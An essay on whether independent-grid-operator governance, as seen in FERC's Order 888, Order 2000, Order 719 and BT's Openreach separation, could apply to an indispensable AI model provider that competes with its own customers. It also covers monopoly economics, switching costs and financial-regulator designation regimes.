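# Governing an indispensable AI provider: lessons from independent grid operators

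## Independent grid operators and the question they raise for AI

An independent system operator (ISO) runs a region's high-voltage electricity grid, and usually its wholesale power markets, without owning the power lines or power plants. A regional transmission organization (RTO) is a US grid operator that meets more federal requirements, though the two are similar in practice. The largest US operator, PJM, serves 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity sales across state lines, regulates most of these operators; the main Texas operator is the exception.

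The United States began setting up independent grid operators in the 1990s to deal with a conflict of interest. A similar conflict could arise in AI if other businesses came to depend on one company's models. Grid operators have managed the conflict in electricity for thirty years, sometimes badly.

### The conflict over the wires

For most of the twentieth century, a single utility generated, carried and delivered the power in each area. Its customers had no other supplier, and in exchange a state commission set its rates. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) traces this bargain back more than a century. The usual justification was natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply some markets more cheaply than two or more. Building a second set of pylons beside the first would be a waste, but several power plants can compete to feed the same line. In 1978 Congress required utilities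 to buy power from independent generators, and by the 1990s many companies could make electricity and wanted to sell it.

Independent generators had to sell their power over a competitor's wires. A utility might own the only line into a town and also an old, costly plant there. If it carries a rival's cheaper power, its own plant stands idle. Without refusing outright, it can claim that the line is full, offer the rival a service that it may cut off first, or delay the paperwork. FERC set out to stop this in *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996), the rule known as Order 888. FERC reasoned that a monopolist with its own power plants will inevitably favor them, and *Regional Transmission Organizations* (1999) repeats that argument.

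### A day at a grid operator

Grids store little electricity, so an operator has to match supply to demand from moment to moment. The work starts the day before, when staff forecast demand for each hour from the weather, the calendar and past use. Plant owners submit offers to supply a certain number of megawatts at a certain price, and the companies that supply homes and businesses submit bids. The operator's software then looks for the cheapest set of plants that can meet demand without overloading any line.

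Suppose a city will need 1,000 megawatts between six and seven in the evening. A wind farm offers 300 at no charge, a nuclear plant 400 at $10 per megawatt-hour, a gas plant 400 at $35, and an old plant inside the city 200 at $90. The operator takes all the wind and nuclear power and 300 megawatts of the gas. Every seller receives $35, the offer of the most expensive plant in use. Now suppose the first three plants lie outside the city and the line into it can carry only 900 megawatts. The old plant has to supply the last 100, and the price inside the city rises to $90 while the price outside stays at $35.

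The limit on that line is an engineering judgment, and a lot of money depends on it. A company that owned the old plant and ran the line would profit from announcing a limit of 900 when 1,000 was safe, and outsiders would struggle to prove that the limit was too low.

On the day itself, plants break down and forecasts turn out wrong. The control room reruns the calculation every few minutes, tells plants to raise or lower their output, and calls on standby reserves. If the gas plant sold 300 megawatts the day before at $35 but delivered only 280, it must buy the missing 20 at the real-time price when accounts are settled afterwards. If that price is $60, the plant is left with 300 × $35 − 20 × $60, or $9,300, for the hour. PJM runs both the day-ahead and real-time energy markets. FERC (2026) lists two more, one for capacity, which is a commitment to have a plant available in a future year,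 and one for ancillary services, such as standby reserves.

An operator owns little besides its control rooms and computers. The utilities still own the lines and collect what customers owe for using them, but the operator runs them. Buyers' payments for energy pass through the operator to sellers, and the operator covers its own costs by charging users fees. The first five ISOs that FERC approved were all non-profits. FERC regulates each operator in its jurisdiction as a public utility in its own right and must approve the operator's rules.

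The companies that use the grid shape the operator's rules through a stakeholder process of committees and votes. Whoever holds the legal right to propose rule changes, known as filing rights, can then submit the result to the federal regulator, FERC, for approval. A market monitor, an expert unit inside or outside the operator, watches for abuse and design flaws and reports to FERC.

### From power pools to Order 719

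Utilities shared the work of dispatch long before anyone called for independent grid operators. In 1927 three utilities in Pennsylvania and New Jersey formed the pool that became PJM. *Governance Structures for an Independent System Operator (ISO)* (Hogan, Hitt and Schmidt, 1996) describes a central staff that forecast demand, scheduled plants, coordinated maintenance and dispatched on cost, while each utility kept the right to run its own plants for its own customers and traded only the difference. The utilities also governed the pool. By 1996 PJM had eight members with one vote each, and significant matters required a unanimous vote. New York's pool also required unanimity. In New England a member's vote grew with the demand it served, which left independent generators with little say.

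In Order 888, FERC left ownership of the lines unchanged but required utilities to provide open access, which meant serving all qualified users on published, non-discriminatory terms and taking service for themselves on the same terms. FERC also required functional unbundling. Unbundling separates a network from the businesses that compete over it, and functional unbundling does this through staffing and rules, a milder step than requiring a separate company or owner. For instance, a utility's power traders could no longer learn about the state of the lines before their rivals did. When FERC reaffirmed the rule in 1997, it estimated the likely savings at $3.8 to $5.4 billion a year.

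Several commenters thought this too weak. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, warned that utilities would still have the incentive and opportunity to exploit their position. Others wanted FERC to make utilities sell their plants or to make ISOs compulsory. FERC chose the less intrusive remedy and published eleven principles for anyone who wanted to set up an ISO. Under the first two, no class of participants may control an ISO's decisions, and neither the ISO nor its employees may have a financial interest in any participant. The other nine cover a single grid-wide tariff, short-term reliability, control of the lines, congestion relief, efficient management, pricing, public information, coordination with neighbors and dispute resolution.

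By 1999 FERC had approved five ISOs, three of which grew out of the old pools. It had first sent back the New England and New York plans because they would have given the utilities too much voting power in the committees. Meanwhile, sales by power marketers, firms that buy and resell electricity, rose from 1.8 million megawatt-hours in the first quarter of 1995 to more than 400 million in the first quarter of 1999, although these figures count some power several times because it was resold.

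Rivals still accused utilities of calculating spare line capacity in their own favor, breaching the separation between traders and grid staff, and running information sites that were hard to use. Many of these accusations never reached a formal finding, so they are weaker evidence than proven cases. FERC took them seriously anyway because customers feared retaliation from the company that carried their power, rulings came too late to rescue lost sales, and a self-serving technical judgment was hard to tell from an honest one after the fact.

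FERC's second reason to act was a coordination problem that did not depend on anyone's motives. A regional grid works electrically as a single machine, but more than 100 owners and 140 control areas were trying to coordinate with one another. A group of utilities that depended on other companies' lines told FERC that operators had ended every scheduled transaction on a Midwest link so that they could do maintenance, but about 500 megawatts kept flowing and the operators could not find the source.

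FERC's Order 2000, issued in December 1999, required an RTO to have four characteristics: independence from market participants, a suitable regional scope, operational authority over the transmission lines it controls, and exclusive authority over short-term reliability. An RTO must also perform eight functions, including running the tariff, managing congestion, monitoring the market and planning new lines. FERC made joining voluntary, arguing that compulsion would take longer and produce more uniform organizations. Critics on the customers' side objected that this left reform to the monopolists who stood to lose from it.

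Blumsack, Macey and Lenhart (2026), in *Why Does Governance of Regional Transmission Organizations Matter Anyway*, call Order 888 a conduct rule and Order 2000 a structural fix that makes discrimination "structurally impossible, not merely prohibited". That claim is too strong, judging by the history they recount. Because joining was voluntary, the founding utilities proposed how the organizations meant to be independent of them would be governed. FERC could accept, reject or attach conditions to these proposals, but it could not write the design itself.

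The benefits are also in dispute. FERC's best estimate in 1999 was that RTOs would save $2.4 billion a year. Phenomenal World reports that households in deregulated states now pay six percent more than households in regulated ones. That comparison covers the whole move to competition, including retail choice, so it doesn't isolate the operators' effect.

The next complaint was that the operators' boards did not listen. FERC's Order 719 (2008) therefore required boards to be responsive, which it defines as being willing to hear the concerns of customers and other stakeholders directly, consider them fully and act on them. FERC assesses each operator on four criteria: whether everyone affected can reach the board, whether the process balances diverse interests fairly, whether the board hears minority views as well as the majority's, and whether the board remains responsive over time.

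An operator's independence and its responsiveness to users are in tension. Hogan and colleagues recognized this in 1996, when they wrote that an ISO should be "independent but also responsive". Users know the grid well and pay for bad rules, so an operator that ignores them will make mistakes. But any channel for their input also lets the largest users steer the operator's decisions. FERC ordered boards to hear everyone and still decide for themselves. The American Public Power Association, which speaks for publicly owned utilities, doubted that the order would have any effect because operators would say they were already responsive enough, and five of them did tell FERC that.

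*Fifteen Years Later* (Helbing, 2023) finds that drawbacks first identified in 2007 still cause concern. *Comments Based on Research from the RTO Governance Research Network* (Blumsack) argues that PJM's governance suited a largely technical body, but that PJM has since taken on a capacity market and high-stakes regional planning without changing its decision-making to match. FERC called a conference on the problem in May 2026.

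### The parallel in AI

People who build AI have begun to compare it to electricity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an infrastructure summit in March 2026 that his company saw "a future where intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water", as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reported. He said people would buy it on a meter. According to IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*, Altman expected model providers' core business to be selling tokens, the small units of text by which they bill.

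Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, finds that the idea of treating AI this way is increasingly common, appearing in outlets as different as *Jacobin* and Reuters. Utility law never had a strict test for which businesses it covered, and it once covered blacksmiths and grain elevators. But these businesses tend to provide inputs that other activities depend on, and to face weak competition because of factors such as natural monopoly or switching costs. Sitaraman asks which layers of AI call for regulation, and with which tools.

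An AI provider's business has roughly five layers:

- Chips and data centers, meaning the specialized processors and the buildings, power and cooling that keep them running.
- Training, the long and expensive computation that turns text and other data into a model.
- Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run it.
- Inference, which is running the trained model to answer requests. Customers usually reach it over the internet.
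- Applications, the products that people actually use, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool.

The conflict appears between the last two layers. OpenAI sells an application, ChatGPT, and also sells metered access to its models, which other companies use to build their own applications. Those companies are both its customers and its competitors, much as the independent generators were to the utilities. A provider in that position could give its own product a new model some weeks early, answer a rival's requests more slowly at busy hours, set the rival's usage limits low, or study its traffic for ideas. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether slow service was meant to favor the provider's own product or resulted from a shortage of chips. FERC had the same difficulty with spare line capacity. This argument is about incentives and is not evidence that any laboratory has treated a customer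 this way.

FERC's engineering reason for grid operators applies less well to AI. Requests to one company's model do not flow into another company's data center the way power flows onto neighboring utilities' lines, so the case for an independent body in AI would have to rest mostly on the conflict of interest.

That conflict does serious harm only when customers cannot leave. In December 2026 several AI laboratories compete, and a customer who dislikes one can often move to another. The question for AI therefore arises only if a provider is indispensable, meaning that its main users could not make up for its withdrawal or failure by switching in time. Under the grid model, an independent operator, separate from the provider's owners, would decide who gets access and on what terms. Nobody appears to have published a design that applies the whole arrangement to an AI company, including the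 separation of owner and operator, the access rules, the board, the votes, the monitor and the regulator. Whether it would suit one has to be inferred from how each of those parts has worked on the grid.

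## How to tell when one AI provider has become indispensable

A town's power line is easy to recognize as indispensable because there may be only one, and building another takes years. It is harder to tell when an AI provider has become indispensable. Someone would have to work out what a rival would cost, how fast customers could move and whether other providers had the capacity to serve them, and then formally find that special rules apply.

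Judging whether a provider has become indispensable involves looking at both costs and users, and the two can lead to different conclusions. The only maker of a cheap puzzle app might be a natural monopoly that nobody needs, while a bank can depend completely on one of five competing software firms.

### The cost of a second provider

Let C(Q) be the cost of answering Q queries. The market is a natural monopoly if

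C(Q) < C(q1) + C(q2)

for every way of splitting Q into two positive amounts, q1 and q2.

In the simplest version for AI, every firm has the same fixed training cost, F, and the same constant cost per query, c. One firm answering Q queries spends F + cQ. Two firms splitting those queries into q1 and q2 spend (F + c·q1) + (F + c·q2), which is 2F + cQ. A single firm therefore saves F, the cost of the second training run, however the two would have split the queries.

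In a made-up example, training costs a firm $5 billion a year because laboratories keep replacing their models, each query costs 1 cent to answer, and users send a trillion queries a year. One firm answering them all would spend $15 billion a year. Two firms would spend $20 billion between them, however they split the queries.

The uneven split would be hard to sustain. The larger firm spreads its training costs over more queries, so it breaks even at about 1.7 cents per query, while the smaller firm needs about 2.7 cents. At a price of 2 cents, the larger firm makes a profit and the smaller one loses money. Unless investors keep covering that loss, the smaller firm eventually stops training new models.

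Rivalry in this example adds F/Q, or half a cent, to the cost of each query, which can be worth paying. A lone provider that could set its own price might charge 3 cents, or $30 billion in total. Two rivals that competed until they only just covered their costs would charge 2 cents, or $20 billion. Much of that $10 billion difference is a transfer from the provider's shareholders to its customers, though, while the second training run uses up chips and electricity. For society as a whole, rivalry is worth its cost only if it makes the service cheaper to run, better or more widely used. If competition cut the running cost of a query from 1 cent to 0.4 cents, two firms would spend $14 billion in all, less than the monopolist's $15 billion.

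The added cost of a second firm also becomes a smaller share of total spending as use grows. At ten trillion queries, two firms would together spend $110 billion, while one firm would spend $105 billion. The market still meets the definition of a natural monopoly, but the saving is under 5 percent. A regulator would therefore need to know how large F is relative to cQ, as well as whether the inequality holds.

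The formula also leaves out differences between products. A second transmission line carries the same electricity as the first, but a second laboratory's model makes different mistakes and does some tasks better, so the money spent training it gives users something the first model did not.

### One leader, several, or many

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, found roughly this cost pattern in the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Training was expensive, answering a query was cheap, and adapting a model to a particular customer added a cost in between. They also identified other pressures toward a single firm. One company could build several models more cheaply than several companies could, early leaders had an advantage, and newcomers struggled to get talent, data and computing power. They concluded that the most capable models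 tended toward natural monopoly and that their makers might need to be regulated like utilities, with requirements such as reasonable prices, quality standards and equal access.

The paper was written when OpenAI was the clear leader. Its market shares came from estimated visits to chatbot websites in July 2023, which are a poor guide to whether a hospital or a bank could do without a particular AI provider.

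Two years later, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) took a more relaxed view in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*. They found that several barriers to entry were lower than competition authorities had feared. Many developers now started from open models and so avoided the huge cost of building their own. Spending was also moving from training models toward running them. In terms of the formula, F was shrinking relative to cQ, which weakens the case for a single firm. Meyers and Bourreau concluded that authorities could not assume consolidation was inevitable, but saw possible chokepoints in access to certain data and in the strength of the largest cloud companies. Two of those companies, Amazon and Microsoft, supported the project, so its facts about entry deserve more weight than its generally favorable view of the large cloud companies' influence.

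The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Firms that adapt someone else's open model compete mostly behind the frontier (the most capable models of the day), where Vipra and Korinek also expected fierce competition. The papers disagree about how many companies can afford to stay at the frontier.

As of December 2026, at least three firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and trail the leaders by some months. Vipra and Korinek allowed for either a single producer or a small number of them. In the three years since they wrote, the market has not narrowed to one firm, but three leaders fit the weaker prediction. It is unclear whether all three can keep recovering their training costs.

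The lag of the open models matters much more to some users than to others. A company that sorts customer emails could fall back on an open model from last spring, and no provider could withdraw it once the company had a copy. A model that is a few months behind may be useless to a security team defending against attackers who use the newest ones. Users also need chips and staff to run a model themselves, and some will not want a Chinese one.

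Markets can also tip toward one firm late and fast. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe how this happened in search, social media and online shopping. One cause was network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. Another was data, because a popular service collects more of it, improves faster and attracts more users. Competition officials admitted to them that their agencies had missed or underrated these dynamics. Stucke and Ezrachi argue that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it.

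AI models may not work the same way. A social network is worth more to its members when their friends join, but a chatbot's answers to one person don't improve just because someone else signs up. The effects in AI are mostly indirect. Heavy use can give a laboratory training data, and a popular model attracts developers who build tools around it. Both could favor a leader, but three years of close competition suggest that neither has yet been decisive.

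### How long users could hold out

A provider is indispensable to a user if the time the user needs to get an adequate replacement working (S) is longer than the time the user can go without the service before serious harm sets in (H).

For electricity, H can be minutes and S can be years. For AI, both vary widely. A student whose chatbot fails can open another within a minute, and could probably wait a week. A bank that uses one company's model to screen payments for fraud might hold suspicious payments for a few hours, but switching to a different model could easily take weeks, because the bank would first have to rewrite its instructions, test them on past cases and satisfy its compliance staff.

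Switching costs are whatever makes S long. Some, such as contracts and retraining, are ordinary, while others grow with use. Meyers and Bourreau point to a user's own history with a service as a possible chokepoint, since an assistant that can draw on years of a company's past work is hard to replace with one that starts without it.

Asking each user whether they could switch providers can still give the wrong result, because in a failure they would all switch at once. Suppose one provider handles half of all queries, and its rivals have room for 20 percent more than they carry now. Any single customer could switch tomorrow, but if the provider shut down, the rivals could absorb only a fifth of its queries. Electricity market monitors use a related check, the pivotal supplier test, to see whether demand can be met without a particular company's plants.

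Finance has the best data on how much firms already rely on outside models. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76 percent of financial firms used OpenAI, 57 percent Google, 35 percent Anthropic and 15 percent DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The first two figures add up to 133 percent, so at least 33 percent of the firms used both OpenAI and Google. That is encouraging, but a firm that uses both may still lack a backup. It may use one model to write code and the other to answer customers, with neither ready to take over the other's work.

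UK financial firms seem to be growing more dependent on outside AI suppliers in general. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that third parties supplied a third of all AI uses, up from 17 percent two years earlier, and that the top three suppliers made up 44 percent of the model providers firms reported. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a newer survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53 percent of high-materiality systems. That figure covers only the most important systems, so it does not show a rise from the earlier third of all uses. Neither survey measures S or H.

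The same concern has reached other industries. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is fast becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

Some dependence is hard to see even from inside a firm. A bank may buy from two software companies and believe it has a backup, while both run on the same laboratory's model. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes that financial institutions have to consider the model developer even where their contract is with another supplier. Main users could turn off their usual provider for a day to see what stops working. This drill would show more than a questionnaire, and regulators could build on the tests of resilience to technology failures that European financial firms already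 have to carry out.

### The family resemblance to a utility

Lawyers have long had to decide which businesses to treat as utilities. Sitaraman compares the method to spotting a family resemblance and lists the features utilities tend to share. Nearly all utilities have the first two features below. They usually also have at least one of the other four, each of which weakens competition.

| Feature | Electricity grid | AI provider in December 2026 |
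|---|---|---|
| An input to many other activities | Yes | Yes, increasingly |
| A service, which users can't trade as they could a good | Yes | Metered access fits, but downloadable weights are closer to a good |
| Natural monopoly or oligopoly | Yes, for the lines | A few firms lead, and economists dispute how lasting that is |
| Network effects | Some, since a wider grid can share reserves | Mostly indirect, through data and developers' tools |
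| Functional monopoly, where some users are captive or switching costs are high | Yes | For some users |
| Interconnection between firms in the same layer | Yes | No |

AI providers already resemble utilities to a fair degree. That does not make any of them indispensable, because utility law has always covered many businesses that people could do without, as the blacksmiths and grain elevators show. The list is more useful for deciding whether some utility rules might apply than for identifying one company that should have an independent operator. Functional monopoly is closest to the test of S against H, because it concerns what particular users can do rather than the structure of the whole market.

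### Who could make the finding

No standalone AI laboratory is on the European or British financial authorities' lists of critical suppliers. Both lists include Google's cloud business, so each system already partly covers one of the three leading model developers, though as a cloud company.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to finance since January 2025. It allows the three European financial authorities to designate a technology supplier as critical based on how important it is to the system, whether it supports essential financial activities, and whether suitable alternatives exist. That last criterion makes DORA the closest existing match to a test of indispensability. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

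At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for direct EU financial oversight in future, according to Business Quarter and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). They gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who helps direct the oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework.

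Once the authorities have designated a supplier, a lead overseer can demand information, investigate, inspect and issue recommendations, with financial penalties in some circumstances. It is unclear how far these powers reach in practice. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control the regulators would gain over US cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The same doubts would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are also American.

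Britain has a separate regime for what it calls critical third parties. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out the legal test. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Ministers must consider how much essential activities rely on the supplier's services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. Financial regulators normally make a recommendation first. The supplier then has about three months to respond, and the Treasury expects to decide within another three. Parliament does not debate or approve the designation.

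The Treasury made its first designations in July 2026, naming four cloud companies: Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other firms in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). British regulators can make and enforce rules written specifically for these suppliers, not just issue recommendations (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). But their oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial system, and banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

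The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring the risk from cloud providers in 2018, and the first designations under this system took effect eight years later. Regulators could now designate an AI laboratory in about six months. To cover health care or the power grid, a government would first need a new law, or at least a new use of an old one.

In the United States, the debate is about the whole AI sector. In August 2026, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation published a proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). They want the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which already oversees eight such sectors, to lead on cyberthreats. Their definition of the sector ranges from chips and data centers to model weights.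 They argue that the industry relies on a handful of models and is so closely connected to other sectors that a single attack could spread across several of them.

The government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Designation would bring AI companies federal help, often free, including incident response, security software and intelligence about threats. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that the government would eventually cover at least frontier models, perhaps through an existing sector such as information technology. He also expected agencies to fight over who would lead. Even if the proposal succeeded, it would not show whether any one provider is indispensable, because it would put the largest laboratory and a small chip supplier in the same category. Nor would federal support oblige a provider to treat its customers fairly.

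### Dependence without favoritism

All three approaches mainly address failure and attack. The regulators would worry about an outage at a designated supplier whether or not that supplier competed with its customers. FERC was concerned about favoritism, which a regulator who looked only at resilience would have no reason to object to as long as the service kept running.

European competition law comes closer to addressing that problem. The Digital Markets Act sets conduct rules for gatekeepers, the large platforms that businesses need in order to reach their customers. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported a draft plan in October to add the Amazon and Microsoft clouds. The Act, too, would then cover computing providers before it covered AI laboratories.

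A sensible trigger for a grid-style operator would require the authority to show both that the provider's main users could not switch before serious harm set in, if they all tried to switch at once, and that the provider competed with some of them. If the authority found dependence but no competing business, resilience rules like Britain's might be enough. If it found favoritism but customers could easily leave, ordinary competition law would be a lighter remedy. Natural monopoly would be supporting evidence, mainly about whether the dependence was likely to last.

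How long a provider stays indispensable matters because an independent operator is much harder to undo than a designation. British regulators regularly review their list of designated companies and can recommend removing one, usually by the same process that added it. An independent operator would have staff, a board and users who had organized their business around its rules. If a strong open-weight model made the provider easy to replace a year later, the operator would still exist and have its own reasons to continue.

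## Separating a network operator from its owners' businesses

If an authority found that an AI provider was indispensable and competed with its own customers, it would have to decide how far to separate the business that supplies those customers from the business that competes with them. Regulators of electricity, gas and telephone networks have used five degrees of separation, from separate accounts to separate owners. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, they started with a mild degree and moved to a stronger one three to twelve years later.

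### The owner's motive

Suppose a company owns both a network and a retail business that uses it. An upgrade would earn the network $10 million but cost the retail business $15 million, because rivals would use the better service to win its customers. A network company with no retail business would build the upgrade, but this company would refuse because it would lose $5 million overall.

If the network's owner held only a share, s, of the retail business, its gain from the upgrade in millions of dollars would be

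10 − 15s

The owner gains from building as long as s, its share of the retail business, is below two-thirds. An owner with half of the retail business would still gain $2.5 million by building. Selling the retail business brings s down to zero and removes the owner's motive not to build. Milder degrees of separation leave that motive in place and restrict how the owner can act on it.

| Degree | What it splits | Favoritism it stops or exposes | What it leaves |
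|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Costs and revenues | Hidden subsidies and discounts | Slow service, shared secrets, biased investment |
| Functional separation | Staff and information | Early access to network data, private terms | Self-serving technical judgments, investment decisions at group level |
| Legal separation | Company, board, managers and employees | Day-to-day direction by the parent | The parent's control of the budget, and its claim on the profits |
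| Independent operator | Control of access and daily operation | Refusing or delaying a rival's use of the network | Whatever decisions the owners keep by contract |
| Ownership separation | Controlling shares and votes | Favoring a sister company | High charges, and a preference for building more network |

### Separate accounts

With separate accounts, a company keeps one board and one workforce but reports the network's costs and revenues separately. If the network charges rivals $10 a line and its own retail business $6, the regulator can see the gap. It can also see whether customers who have no other network are covering the retail business's losses.

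BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, still has to produce accounts like this, and the results depend heavily on the accounting rules. *Volume 6 regulatory financial reporting*, from the communications regulator Ofcom, sets out the current rules. Ofcom changed the rate at which BT revalues its ducts, copper lines and poles each year from a measure of retail price inflation to a flat 3 percent, starting in April 2026. For a hypothetical £10 billion of such assets, revaluing at 4 percent instead of 3 would add £100 million to their value in a single year. BT must disclose the effect of any change in method that moves certain figures by more than 5 percent or £5 million, whichever is higher.

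Financial accounts work best against favoritism in prices. They show little about a repair that took a week longer for a rival's customer, or a cable the company decided not to lay.

### Separate staff and information

FERC chose functional separation as the remedy in Order 888. A utility had to take service on the same terms as everyone else and state separate rates for generation, transmission and ancillary services, according to FindLaw. It also had to get its information about the lines from the same electronic network as its customers.

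These rules made secret discounts and early tips easier to catch, but they did much less to prevent bias in technical judgments. Peskoe (2023), in *Replacing the Utility Transmission Syndicate’s Control*, recounts how FERC came to doubt the rules. In Order 2000, FERC complained that standards of conduct would need "constant and extensive policing" and would draw it into the details of companies' internal communications. In 2007 it found that utilities still had the incentive and the ability to discriminate wherever the rules left them significant discretion, such as in estimating spare line capacity.

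The EU had a similar experience, even though its 2003 laws required legal as well as functional separation of electricity and gas networks. In *The unbundling regime* (2010), the European Commission concluded that these rules "have not led to effective unbundling". The Commission had reason to be hard on the old law because it had just secured a tougher one, but its conclusion still counts against both legal and functional separation.

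In Britain, functional separation failed mainly over investment. BT promised Ofcom in 2005 that it would run its local network through a division called Openreach, which serves BT's own retail business and rival broadband companies. According to Ofcom's *Delivering a more independent Openreach* (2017), BT still made big investment decisions at group level, where it could favor its retail businesses. Rules on how Openreach handled a rival's order did not cover where or when BT would lay fiber. In the example above, BT could treat every customer equally on the old network and still refuse the upgrade.

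BT's competitors were harsher. The broadband company TalkTalk complained in *Legal separation of Openreach* (2017) that the model relied on rules of behavior "that BT gamed", and called for full structural separation. TalkTalk stood to gain from that separation, but its complaint resembles FERC's about policing.

### A separate company inside the same group

In July 2016 BT offered to strengthen the functional separation of Openreach, its network division, but Ofcom rejected the offer. Under this offer, Openreach would have remained a division without its own company directors, and no employees would have transferred to it. BT's chief executive and finance chief would have stayed closely involved in managing it. They could have seen confidential information that BT's competitors gave Openreach when it consulted them about new investments.

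Ofcom prepared to impose legal separation, and in March 2017 BT agreed to it voluntarily. Openreach became a subsidiary with about 32,000 employees, its own strategy, and a board with an independent chair and a majority of independent members. Its articles of association require it to act in the interests of all its customers equally. BT's executives lost access to rivals' confidential consultations with Openreach.

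BT kept Openreach's shares, the physical network and the final say over finances. Openreach controls the network under a contract and sets its own strategy, but Ofcom says it does so "within a financial envelope set by BT Group". BT (2017) described a broader "strategic and financial framework" that BT would define. BT can also veto the board's choice of chief executive or remove directors, as long as it notifies Ofcom.

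The agreement covers cases like the $10 million upgrade. If Openreach proposes an investment and BT refuses because it could harm BT as a whole, BT has to notify the regulator, Ofcom, but does not have to make the investment. An AI company that moved its model service into a subsidiary could keep similar control over it through its chip budget.

Ofcom originally wanted Openreach to own the assets it depended on. It dropped this demand because Openreach and the rest of BT shared parts of the network that would have been costly to divide, and because transferring the assets could have weakened BT's ability to meet its debts, including its pension obligations. Pensions also delayed the transfer of staff, because the government had to extend a guarantee to the employees who moved. BT did not report meeting the remaining conditions until October 2018, nearly 19 months after the agreement.

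A dedicated unit at Ofcom has monitored the arrangement ever since. Ofcom's *Monitoring of compliance with the new governance arrangements relating to Openreach* (2017, since updated) includes the September 2025 finding that the commitments continued to work well. BT and Openreach had each reported few breaches, and Ofcom had opened no new formal investigations. This is good evidence that the companies follow the rules, but weaker evidence that Openreach invests as an independent company would, because nobody can observe what an independent Openreach would have built.

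People still move between BT and Openreach. Jackson (2026), in *Openreach Chairman Mike McTighe steps down as UK Board gets reshuffled*, reported that BT's finance chief would join the Openreach board in December 2026 as BT's nominee. Openreach's next finance chief will come from BT's financial planning department. The agreement allows both appointments, and the same reshuffle brought in a former Vodafone executive. But a manager who expects to return to the parent company may be reluctant to oppose it, even if no one has told them to hold back.

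BT may soon have a stronger motive to favor its own retail business. Its purchase of TalkTalk would add a large retailer that once campaigned for BT's breakup, and so give BT more retail profit to protect. In October 2026 the chief executive of Virgin Media O2, a rival network company, called for a full investigation of the acquisition, according to Telecompaper's *UK Weekly* (2026). Telecompaper also relayed a Financial Times report that Virgin Media O2 was close to a deal to use Openreach's fiber and stop upgrading its own network. If both deals went ahead, legal separation would have to protect more customers, who would have fewer alternatives.

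### An independent operator and the owners' remaining control

Under the American model, the body that decides who uses the power lines owns no power plants that it could favor. Utilities still own the lines and still have a motive to favor their own plants. Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, argues that they also kept much of their control.

Seven investor-owned utilities, with a combined stock market value of $270 billion in 2023, own the vast majority of the lines in PJM's region. When utilities join a grid operator, they sign an agreement that gives the operator some decisions and leaves others to the utilities. Peskoe finds that the decisions utilities keep let them work around the operator.

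One of these decisions is what to build locally. A grid operator analyzes the projects in its regional plan and opens some of them to competing builders, while a utility can approve its own local plan. In 2023 the utility Entergy proposed two high-voltage projects in Texas and Louisiana costing $2.5 billion. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, would ordinarily plan lines of that size. Entergy avoided MISO's scrutiny and the risk of losing the work to another company by calling the projects local.

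Spending in MISO's region fits this account. Annual spending on projects that the utilities planned themselves rose from $1.1 billion in 2010–2013 to $2.7 billion in 2014–2019. MISO's regional investment was negligible from 2013 until MISO approved $10.3 billion of projects in 2021. But replacing old equipment would also have raised local spending, and the 2021 approvals show that the utilities had not blocked regional planning permanently.

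The clearest test came in PJM in 2020, when a group of members, including customers and an outside developer, wanted PJM to plan the replacement of old lines. Utilities there decide when to retire a line and can then rebuild it with little oversight. According to one analysis that Peskoe cites, utilities earned 16 to 24 percent more from rebuilds and other local projects than from regional ones. The utilities filed a competing proposal to keep planning the replacements themselves.

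PJM sided with the utilities and told FERC that it could not expand its planning role unless they granted it the authority. FERC agreed, citing one clause that reserved to the utilities any rights they had not specifically granted to PJM and another that preserved their right to maintain their lines. Consumer advocates and others appealed.

Before a new power plant can connect, engineers study which parts of the grid need strengthening, and the plant's developer pays for the upgrades. Operators may delegate these studies to the utilities, some of which own competing plants. Lauren Azar, a former Wisconsin regulator, alleged to FERC in 2022 that some MISO utilities used unrealistic scenarios that raised developers' costs. The conflict of interest is plain whether or not she is right, and PJM's market monitor has recommended having an independent third party do the studies.

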